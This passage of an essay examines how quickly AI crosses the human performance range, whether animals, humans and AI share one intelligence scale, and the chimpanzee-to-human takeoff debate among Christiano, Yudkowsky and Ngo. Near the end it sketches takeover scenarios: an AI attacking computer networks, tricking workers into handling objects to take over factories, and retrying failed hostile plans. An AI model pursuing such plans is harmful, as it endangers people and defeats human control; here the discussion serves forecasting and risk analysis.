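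That person, who had practised on 500 pictures, was one of only two whose results appear in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The other had practised on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0%. So a few hundred practice pictures may account for much of the distance between an untrained person and the "top" of the human range, and more practice might have raised the top further. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people much more thoroughly and counted every valid label for a picture as correct. They found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On that measure, AI may have taken about eight years from AlexNet to reach the top, not three, though the two ways of scoring aren't strictly comparable. That is still much less time than chess or Go took.

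*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) estimates that AI took about ten years to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. The 1996 program found 88.4% of the diseased eyes, more than the specialists' average of 82%, but raised false alarms for 16.5% of the healthy ones, compared with the specialists' 5%. Google's 2016 program found 97.5% and raised false alarms for 6.6%. Both dates concern only the top of the human range, since someone without medical training couldn't make the diagnosis at all.

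Johnson's end date also comes from the best published result, and most products may take longer to reach that level. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later test of seven programs on more than 300,000 images from American veterans. Each program found between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Six months in Go

The best counterexample to these slow crossings, and the one that first persuaded Alexander, is AlphaGo, which went from beating a professional to beating Lee Sedol in six months. That is compatible with the figure of over thirty years, which covers a different stretch of the scale. Anyone following the programs' ranks could watch them climb for decades, but waiting for a win against a professional left almost no warning before the champion lost.

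People who followed computer Go were surprised too. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match against Lee, quotes the president of the British Go Association calling AlphaGo's earlier victory over the professional Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* proposes measuring such jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equal. By this measure, the size of AlphaGo's jump depends on which forecast it is compared with. Many experts had thought such a victory was still a decade away, but in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in about four years, which was off by only a year.

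AlphaGo also used far more hardware than earlier Go programs. One Slate Star Codex reader put the total at 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics processors, though another pointed out that the later version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine. The jump therefore came partly from a new method and partly, at least at first, from more spending. A general AI could make a similar jump near the top of the human range if one company combined a new method with a sudden increase in spending. Companies already spending close to what they could afford would have less room for such an increase.

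### What the list leaves out

Six tasks are a small sample, and four of them are games. AI Impacts warned that the pattern may be less common in other tasks and that it hadn't properly investigated arithmetic, where machines surpassed people long ago. Omitting such tasks makes crossings of the human range look slower than they usually are. But a list of completed crossings also omits every task on which machines are still below the best humans, which makes crossings look faster.

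A few cases from other lists partly fill the gap. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' work, gives 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from Loki, a program that was better than average in 1997, to Cepheus, which played essentially perfectly in 2015. For summarising texts, the project gives 14 years just from beginner to average. For the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts guessed that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade, though it found that programs took only two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best.

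The human range in games is also peculiar because people learn games late and most hardly practise. A chess beginner may have learned the rules last week, while a grandmaster has worked at the game since childhood. If everyone had trained equally hard, the worst players would be much better and the range would be narrower. So practice accounts for part of the range that programs took decades to cross, but not all of it. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with the Novag Super Constellation, a stand-alone chess computer rated 1631 in 1984, a little above the average player. A program on a personal computer had passed the best humans by 2005, so even the upper part of the range took machines about 21 years to cross.

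The pace of hardware improvement may matter more for forecasts. The same discussion at Slate Star Codex suggests why it made chess progress so steady. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves and replies to a certain depth, and each extra move multiplied the work, so computers that doubled in speed at regular intervals could add depth only at a steady rate. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, found the same pattern in data on games, where exponential growth in hardware gave roughly linear growth in Elo ratings, or less. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes only 30% to 50% of recent gains in chess to hardware and the rest to better programming.

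From about 2012, developers bought many more computers instead of waiting for prices to fall. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, reports that the computing used in the largest AI experiment grew 300,000-fold in six years, or roughly tenfold a year. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so a developer with a fixed budget would have needed 22 to 66 years for the same increase. If the games took decades mainly because hardware improved slowly, a task on which developers use ten times more computing each year could take only a few years, as ImageNet did.

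### Alexander's explanations

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tried to reconcile Grace's record with the strong intuition that Einstein and an average person are nearly equal in intelligence. He considered Grace's mutation argument and three other explanations.

He liked the mutation argument but thought it left too much unexplained. He wrote that mutations may be why people differ, but that an average person surely still differs immeasurably more from a mouse than from Einstein. This mixes design and performance, two of the quantities that the diagrams leave undefined. The mouse may well be much further away in design. But damage to a good design can reduce its performance by almost any amount, just as a broken rocket car can be slower than a bicycle. So mutations could make people's performance differ enormously even if their brains are nearly identical.

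His next explanation is that human brains are built for other things and have to emulate a chess player, which they do badly. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. If she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, it does only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. Similarly, a brain does very complicated calculations to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. On this account, good chess players and calculating prodigies can use more of their brain's computing power directly.

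If this is right, people should differ widely at chess and much less at seeing. A machine should match a bad chess player almost at once but take a long time to reach the best, while in vision it should be slow to match anyone and then pass everyone quickly. AI Impacts' table fits this quite well. In it, AI spent about 0 years below the human range and 49 inside it for chess, and over 14 below and 3 inside for ImageNet. However, ImageNet isn't a pure test of natural vision, because people have to learn some of its distinctions, such as telling a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees (both large white dogs).

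Alexander himself doubted the explanation because of self-driving cars. Driving uses abilities the brain is built for, yet his impression in 2017 was that the cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. He did not measure this, and rare accidents count for a lot in driving. People learn scientific research and programming late and with difficulty, as they do chess. So even if the explanation is correct, it gives no reason to expect a narrow human range in the work that would make AI most powerful.

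Another possibility is that machines are never at a general human level, but are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. The poker and picture programs both behaved like this. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* recounts that PsOpti, a poker program from 2002, confused most human opponents but lost to the professional Gautam Rao, who exploited its inability to model how he played. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked 676 apparent mistakes by a model that was right on more than 96% of ImageNet pictures. They found that 298 weren't clear mistakes, but about 40% of the remaining 378 were obviously wrong to a human, including one where the model took dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

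Alexander accepted that machines are uneven but was still surprised that the average so often falls within the human range. One of his readers answered that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody organises a match in compiling spreadsheets or winning over voters. This explains why so many famous comparisons are close, but not why they stay close for so long. Chess programs took decades to progress from losing against beginners to beating champions.

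The last explanation is that the wide-range view is right. Humans may be so far above every other animal that even modest differences between them are large in absolute terms, as on Alexander's invented scale, where the village idiot is nearer to the chimpanzee than to Einstein. He compares humans to blue whales, writing that the absolute difference in size between a bacterium and an elephant is smaller than the difference between two subspecies of blue whale, because evolution made that one kind of animal enormous.

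Alexander's closest thing to a measurement was brain volume. In a sample of 46 European-American men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. He gives 275 to 500 for chimpanzees, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander calls the two differences about the same, which is roughly true only for the largest chimpanzee brains, though he would adjust somewhat in chimpanzees' favour because they weigh less than people. He also argues that volume understates how much people differ, because most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. But nothing suggests that the man with the smallest brain was a village idiot or the man with the largest an Einstein. Alexander called the comparison very weak, and it shows only that a wide human range isn't absurd.

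Alexander saw good and bad news in this last explanation. AI that improves at a steady pace would take a long time to cross the human range in common sense, scientific planning and politics, as it did in chess. But evolution produced the huge human lead over other animals quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once a certain level of general ability is reached. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. The AI of 2017 didn't scale up that easily, because every better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work, but he thought that later AI might after reaching some critical mass. So if he is right about why the human range is wide, chess may be a poor guide to how long a general AI would take to cross it.

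## The case that no single scale holds animals, humans and AI

The narrow-range and wide-range views disagree about where the village idiot belongs on the scale of intelligence, but both assume that a single scale exists. Some philosophers deny that it does. If they are right, chimpanzee-level AI is not a definite stage that machines pass through, and nobody can give a single answer to how long they will take to get from there to superintelligence.

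### Familiar and strange minds

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, a chess program ranks below humans even though it beats them at chess, because it can do almost nothing else. AI that matches humans in all areas comes next, followed by superintelligence.

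Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that what counts as "human level" keeps changing. People thought of chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. They also question why humans should be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. Their main objection is that to give a mind a single score, someone has to list the kinds of task it might face and decide how much each one counts. They write that one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, gives a very different result.

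For example, suppose a rat scores 60 at navigation and 0 at writing, and a language model scores 10 and 80. If the two abilities count equally, the model wins by 45 to 30. If navigation counts for three-quarters of the total, the rat wins by 45 to 27.5. The scores don't show which weighting is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general the wider its range of goals and environments, but there are so many of both that they see only arbitrary ways to reduce this capacity to one number. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI's abilities are uneven, with the mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills that Alexander had also considered. "Strange" means only that a mind is unlike ours, so a strange mind need not be a lesser one.

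They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls AI with such a profile a "savant system". She includes chatbots like ChatGPT, which struggle with some tasks that adults find basic, such as counting. Yet their makers would have to "dumb down" the chatbots' other skills to match a normal human's. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

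Her warning would apply even if there were a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but they may take different paths. Similarly, an AI could equal a human's total score without ever resembling a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### What an obvious mistake shows

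If intelligence were linear, a single mistake that no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, might show that a system is far below our level. Critics of image-recognition programs have made this argument using adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes that people don't notice but that cause a program to misidentify them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond by citing a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat falling for an optical illusion as proof that someone lacks general intelligence.

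By the same reasoning, we can't infer from a language model's high IQ score that it has the other abilities that may go with such a score in people, because that link is a fact about one species. Errors still matter when they affect a particular job. A driving program that fails to see certain pedestrians is unsafe, however intelligent it is otherwise.

*Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a discussion post, argues that a scale with one dimension can't hold both humans and AI. When its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, the model produced 401. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, and the author couldn't imagine any human with that combination of strengths and weaknesses.

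Its examples did not hold up well. The author had also believed that Gemini couldn't finish a Pokémon game, but had to add a correction because Gemini had finished one. One reader gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another thought the task unfair because language models process text in chunks called tokens, only some of which contain a space. This reader compared it to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T.

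The author replied that the surprise was how sharply the models' abilities fell off from one task to the next, and that the particular task didn't matter. This defence is reasonable, since fixing one weakness doesn't make a model's abilities even. But if developers fix most such weaknesses within a year or two, unevenness will matter much less to a forecast that covers decades.

### What chimpanzee-level AI could mean

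Someone might call an AI chimpanzee-level because its hardware is as powerful as a chimpanzee's brain, because it passes the tests that chimpanzees pass, or because it can do everything a chimpanzee can. An AI might meet one of these criteria decades before it meets another.

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec used computer hardware to forecast when robots would match the minds of different animals. He expected robots with minds like a lizard's by 2010, then like a mouse's and a monkey's, and like a human's by 2040. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) moved the date for lizard-like robots to 2020 and thought a mouselike robot could arrive within about 30 years.

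Moravec based the ladder on the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so he estimated that matching the retina takes more than 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). In what he called a "risky extrapolation", he then estimated that imitating a gram of nervous tissue takes about 50,000 MIPS and that imitating a 1,500-gram human brain takes almost 100 million MIPS.

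By the same rule, matching a chimpanzee's brain would take roughly 14 to 25 million MIPS, assuming each of its 275 to 500 cubic centimetres weighs about a gram. A human brain is three to five times heavier. Moravec reported that the computing power available for a given price had doubled each year in the 1990s, and at that pace hardware would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about two years. So if hardware were all that mattered, chimpanzee-level AI would give very little warning.

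But hardware was not all that mattered. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, mentions several supercomputers that could do more than 10 trillion operations a second. By his rule, that much computing power matches about 200 grams of brain, a little less than a small chimpanzee has, yet the machines were not nearly as capable as an ape. He didn't expect them to be, because somebody still had to write the programs and roboticists couldn't use the supercomputers. The vehicles his company was building had about as much computing power as a guppy's brain.

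Chess doesn't fit a single scale either. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, notes that machines became world champions with about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power, or about 50 grams of brain. His explanation was that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and hardly anyone else could. That fits Alexander's idea that brains emulate chess players badly. The chess result also means a machine with far less computing power than a chimpanzee could beat every human at some task.

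Moravec accepted in the 1990s that his assumption could fail. He wrote that if computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain and robots still lacked particular animal skills, then brains must have some ability that computers don't.

### Machines in the animal laboratory

Researchers have given machines the tests that psychologists give to animals, to find out which animal skills the machines lack. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, more than 60 programs each controlled a ball in a simulated arena and gained points by touching smaller balls that stood for food. The organisers prepared 300 tasks, almost all from research on animals, and kept them secret. A program might have to go around a transparent wall, push a block to reach food, or remember food that had rolled out of sight. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced the arena, suggested that such tests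 could distinguish between abilities that occur together in animals but can occur separately in AI.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. It excluded another 24 programs that couldn't reliably reach food in an open arena, which any wild animal must be able to do. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The best program earned 49%. Children and programs did about equally well at reaching food in the open and at choosing the better of two visible rewards. The children did better on all the harder tasks, although both groups did badly with tools.

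The kinds of mistake are more informative than the averages. Programs that could reach food in an ordinary arena did much worse when the walls and floor had odd colours, which suggests they had learned to respond to irrelevant details. Such changes didn't confuse the children. But the children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, so the scores don't compare speed fairly.

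No animal played the game, so the results can't show which animal the programs had matched. Even children are an awkward reference point. Voudouris and colleagues cite research showing that children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10 years old. A crow has done this, so an intelligence test based on that task alone would place the crow above most six-year-olds.

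Language models did badly in the arena too. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models passed some of the easiest ones, but the children did better at every level of difficulty. Part of the problem was that a model received one picture, wrote a command such as "turn 180 degrees", and saw nothing more until the turn was over, so it could miss food it had turned past. It also had at most 30 rounds of commands per task, while children could keep adjusting until time ran out.

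Clumsy controls can't explain all the failures on spatial tasks. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) showed models a walk through an environment and asked multiple-choice questions about the directions and distances between landmarks. In another test, based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's work with rats in the 1940s, the models had to find a shortcut that the walk hadn't shown them. The best models of the time performed near chance on key spatial tests, even when they were given a bird's-eye map instead of the view from the ground. They did much better on some tests of attention and short-term memory, especially in text form.

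A model can write essays and still fail such tests because it is trained mostly to predict text. People have published an enormous number of essays, but they rarely write down what someone crossing a room sees from moment to moment. A rat has to keep track of where it is while its view changes, and its ancestors did the same for hundreds of millions of years. The models in these two studies date from 2024, and later ones may well navigate better. But the studies still count against the ladder, because those models could write essays and computer code but couldn't do what a rat does.

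*Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a newer comparison, tested real mice and learning programs in an arena where a predator punishes careless movement with a blast of air. The mice avoided the predator after a single blast, while the programs typically needed several. The mice also waited and watched from beside walls and obstacles, but the programs headed straight for the goal. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison of learning ability, because mice inherit their caution and the programs start with none.

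In another competition, Mouse vs. AI, mice and programs do the same visual tasks. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026), which describes winning entries, reports that networks with more layers can be worse at some of these tasks, particularly when they must cope with altered images. So a design change that helps elsewhere doesn't necessarily bring a program closer to a mouse. None of these experiments shows a system matching a mouse in general, then a monkey, then a person.

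### Ayumu and the students

Even the order of the animals is less certain than the diagrams suggest. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat nine university students at a memory test. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, before white squares replaced them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order, which someone guessing would manage once in 120 tries. The students got worse as the numerals appeared more briefly, but Ayumu hardly did.

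According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that human ancestors had traded this kind of memory for abilities such as language. If so, a single scale could not represent the change, because our ancestors would have improved in some abilities while declining in another.

But Ayumu had practised extensively and the students hadn't. The psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson raised this objection, which Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a blog post withdrawing earlier praise of Ayumu. When Cook and Wilson gave two students adequate practice, both substantially outperformed Ayumu. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees getting 80% of trials right with eight numerals, so the comparison may not be settled, but the original result no longer shows that chimpanzees have the better memory.

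This removes the best-known case of a chimpanzee beating humans at a mental task, which helps the case for a single scale. It also shows how much a ranking can depend on training. Ayumu beats unpractised students but loses to practised ones, and neither comparison is obviously the right one for placing the two species on a scale. Comparisons with AI have the same problem, because the Animal-AI programs had trained in the arena and the language models had not.

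### When one axis may be good enough

A defender of the diagrams can accept all this and reply that the line is only an approximation. If minds that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single number may capture most of what matters.

Tests of language models give this view some support. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that their scores shared two dimensions, one closely related to model size. But larger models weren't consistently more like humans. In one memory task, models, like people, responded more to misleading items than to control items, but they gave far more false alarms on the control items than people did. A scale that orders language models sensibly therefore need not include humans, let alone other animals.

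Abilities that are correlated within one group may not be correlated outside it. People who multiply quickly may tend to be good at other mental work too, but a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any of them and can't do that other work. To place humans, chimpanzees and AI on one scale, someone would have to show that abilities are correlated across all three.

A better defence is that the weights stop mattering once one mind is ahead in everything. If a later language model scored 70 at navigation and 95 at writing, it would beat the rat in the earlier example under any weighting. People could also recognise an AI that was better than humans at nearly everything without agreeing on a scale. One reader of the discussion post expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought a single line was good enough to describe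 that change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from machines. Even if the reader is right, the line doesn't show how far ahead the AI is or when it was level with a chimpanzee.

### A separate interval for each ability

Without a single scale, there are as many intervals between animal and superhuman performance as there are abilities. What matters for warning time is which abilities a particular harm requires. A harm becomes possible when AI acquires the last ability it needs, and the danger begins with whichever harm becomes possible first:

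date of a harm = latest date among the abilities it needs

start of danger = earliest date among the harms

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes good enough at writing software in year 3, at planning in year 6, at navigating like a rat in year 15 and at handling objects in year 20. An attack on computer networks needs only software and planning, so it becomes possible in year 6. Taking over factories and running them without people needs all four abilities, so it becomes possible only in year 20. Anyone who treats rat-level AI as the first warning sign will see it nine years after the network attack became possible, while someone who watches for software skills will have three years of warning before it.

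The AI doesn't need to have every ability itself. A reader of the discussion post observed that ChatGPT can't accurately predict the output of JavaScript programs, but can as soon as someone connects it to software that runs them. Similarly, if the AI in the example could pay or trick workers into moving around and handling objects for it, the factory takeover would become possible in year 6 as well. Forecasters who test a model without tools or human help may therefore expect the danger later than it arrives.

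Another reader hoped that unevenness would make AI safer, because a system with hostile goals might still make serious errors. That is plausible for long plans in which every step has to work. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 8% of plans with 50 steps. But such errors offer less protection if the AI can start again after a failure. If its attempts are independent and nobody stops it, it has a better than even chance of succeeding by the ninth.

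## What the step from chimpanzee to human shows

People who expect a sudden jump in AI usually cite the evolution of humans from ancestors with roughly a chimpanzee's abilities. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion post, gives the standard version of the argument. In a geologically short time, those ancestors' descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. If a modest change in brains did that, a modest change in software might turn an almost useless AI into a dominant one.

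Living chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, and both have evolved since. The argument requires only that we had an ancestor with about a chimpanzee's abilities, and the fossils are at least consistent with this. BrainFacts' *Brain Evolution* puts the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis*, an ancestor that lived three million years ago, at about 450 grams, within the range of chimpanzees today. Modern human brains weigh 1,300 to 1,400 grams.

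### A small cause and an enormous effect

In a 2021 exchange about the speed of takeoff, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Such a small gap in brain technology is compatible with his 2008 diagram, because it can still be much larger than the differences between people.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument at greater length. Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why only they went to the moon. Human brains have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that they are three or four times larger. Human brains also grew gradually,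 so a series of small steps was enough to produce an enormous gap.

The supplement compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. After 500 generations, a reaction that starts with 100 neutrons has fewer than one left if each generation is 1% smaller than the last, and about 14,500 if each is 1% larger. The physics is the same in both cases, and an engineer can move from the first to the second by adding a little uranium. The supplement calls this a threshold effect and argues that intelligence probably has at least one.

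The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't establish where the threshold is. A model three or four times larger than today's might cross it, or crossing it might take a new design and ten years of research. The sizes of past models suggest that the comparison is little help in predicting dates. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or a little over five quadruplings, in four years. Each quadrupling was at least as large as the growth from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, and none led to AI taking over the world. The next one might, but the comparison gives no reason to think it more likely to do so than the one after.

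An Astral Codex Ten post used evolution to estimate how long AI might take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. If evolutionary history began 500 million years ago and AI history began with a Dartmouth College conference in the mid-1950s, then the seven million years between chimpanzee and human correspond to about one year of AI research. The post calls this comparison very forced, and the result depends on the starting points. Starting AI history in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks popular, gives about seven weeks.

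### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a more gradual takeoff, mainly because people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI should therefore come before the thing itself, and it would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they seem to be slightly worse versions of humans that have had almost no effect on the world.

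His answer, which Richard Ngo, another researcher, quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, has four steps:

1. Evolution did not mainly select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's success in life depends little on these abilities.
2. So simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at them. Evolution had no reason to make those changes earlier.
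3. What evolution selects for can shift quickly when a species or its environment changes. Once these abilities began to pay, they improved fast, and the result looks like a jump.
4. AI developers want useful systems from the start, and will make any simple change that adds a lot of usefulness. AI at the corresponding stage will therefore already be useful, and later gains will be smoother.

One objection is that evolution always selects for reproductive success, which human intelligence has greatly increased. Christiano replies that evolution can't select for skills that will be useful only to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from teaching others what they know, even though their group benefits a great deal.

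Astral Codex Ten explains the reply with the analogy of a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices and fixes this, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. The company has only corrected an oversight that few chief executives would make, though an observer might think it had suddenly become far more capable. In Christiano's view, our ancestors were like this company, but AI developers are not.

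If Christiano is right, "chimpanzee-level" is a misleading label for a stage of AI development. He has said elsewhere that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outcompete humans in those fields. Watching for useful machines would then reveal this stage early, whereas people looking for something like an ape would miss it entirely.

Ngo points out, though, that even the gradual takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts. Christiano measures takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

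In his reply, he explains why the step from chimpanzee to human might have been abrupt even if progress in AI is not. This doesn't show that progress in AI will be smooth. His evidence for that is the history of other technologies, which mostly improved in small steps.

### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky argued against this in 2021, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten reprints. He thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other subjects that no animal's ancestors faced, so natural selection could not have trained a species for each of them. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants too.

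He takes this as evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after the split from chimpanzees, yet humans gained a huge number of abilities at once. So some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must bring all those abilities with it, whether or not evolution was selecting for them.

Yudkowsky partly agrees with Christiano. Developers are aiming for generality and evolution was not, so he expects AI's path to look at least somewhat different from evolution's. His examples in 2021 were MuZero, which learned to play many games, and GPT-3, which wrote text on almost any subject. He thought both had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", being better than a chimpanzee at a wide range of tasks but less intelligent in a deeper sense.

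Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether part of deep generality is useful without the rest. If developers can build a tenth of it and sell the result, competition will push them to do so, and people will see AI's effects grow. If the parts do little until all of them are in place, developers could select for usefulness throughout and still see a sudden jump at the end. Shallow AI would be useful for years before that jump, but people could infer little from its usefulness about how close deep AI was. The language models that people already pay for therefore fit Christiano's account, but Yudkowsky's also allows for them.

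Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, explains away the most important exception, and then returns to the default. That seems a fair criticism of Christiano's conclusion. But it doesn't restore the original argument, because developers may have good reason not to repeat the chimpanzee example, which makes it weak evidence about what they will do. Alexander concluded from the exchange that the example shouldn't count for much. It still supports the possibility that small changes can have very large effects on what a mind can do.

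### Ngo's two questions

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their AI much more powerful. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, but said he found it very hard to make either one precise.

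If Christiano's view requires both answers to be yes, and the answers are independent, these figures imply only a 15% chance that he is right. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the arguments were speculative and covered a small part of what determines takeoff speed.

His question about chimpanzees matters because there are several possible reasons why they have so little culture. Ngo thinks they have good social skills and good general abilities, such as memory, but lack language, teaching and accurate imitation. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano proposes, which is that evolution didn't select for these cultural skills directly. Language, for instance, is useless to the first animal that has it, because no other animal understands it. Ngo wasn't fully convinced, since altruism faces a similar obstacle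 and seems to have evolved anyway, starting among relatives. But he could imagine people successfully breeding chimpanzees for culture within a few thousand years.

He gave a 40% chance that culture isn't very useful to an animal until its other abilities are close to human. This would be bad news for Christiano, because a jump could then occur even if selection had favored culture all along. Ngo's example is the accuracy of copying. Suppose each learner acquires a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. Counting its inventor, the average number of people who ever have it is

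N = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 50%, a skill reaches two people on average. At 90% it reaches 10, at 95% it reaches 20, and at 99% it reaches 100. Raising p from 50% to 55% barely changes the average, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it. So steady improvement in memory or attention could make culture grow suddenly. The formula probably exaggerates how suddenly, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Animals might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, and their culture would then grow one skill at a time.

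The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for an animal to learn without strong general abilities. This too would suggest that AI could gain important skills rapidly once it had the prerequisites.

On the question about developers, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers have overlooked good ideas before. They largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* described the limits of early ones. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

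An overlooked idea could also have a larger effect in AI than in most other technologies, because computing power keeps growing while the idea goes unnoticed. If good ideas mainly replace computing power, this growth makes progress smoother. If they make computing power more effective, the same idea causes a bigger jump the later someone finds it. Ngo leaned toward the second possibility for modern AI but was very uncertain.

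His other worry is that developers shape a neural network's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a training task and letting an automatic procedure adjust the network. If they can't specify the abilities they want, they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope those abilities follow, as happened with GPT-3. Their process would then resemble evolution more than Christiano assumes, since both would produce abilities they weren't selecting for.

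A defender of Christiano can answer that his reply doesn't require developers to find every simple improvement. Evolution went hundreds of millions of years without producing technology because it wasn't selecting for it. Even careless developers keep checking whether their systems are useful, so they will notice when a change makes a system much more useful. Ngo himself adds that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to manage everything alone to survive. Incomplete AI can therefore be valuable, which makes a long useless stage less likely. For these reasons, Ngo's 30% seems to be an estimate for a stricter claim than the one Christiano needs.

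### Counting neurons

The argument for a jump starts from the claim that human brains are enlarged primate brains with few changes in design. Neuron counts mostly support this claim. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with its number of neurons, and the expected division of neurons between the cortex (the outer layer, important for perception and thought) and the rest of the brain. Only its total number of neurons stands out. The table takes most whole-brain figures from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* and the macaque figure from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The animals' cortical figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* and the human one from *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

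| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1 to 3 billion (range includes baboons) |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
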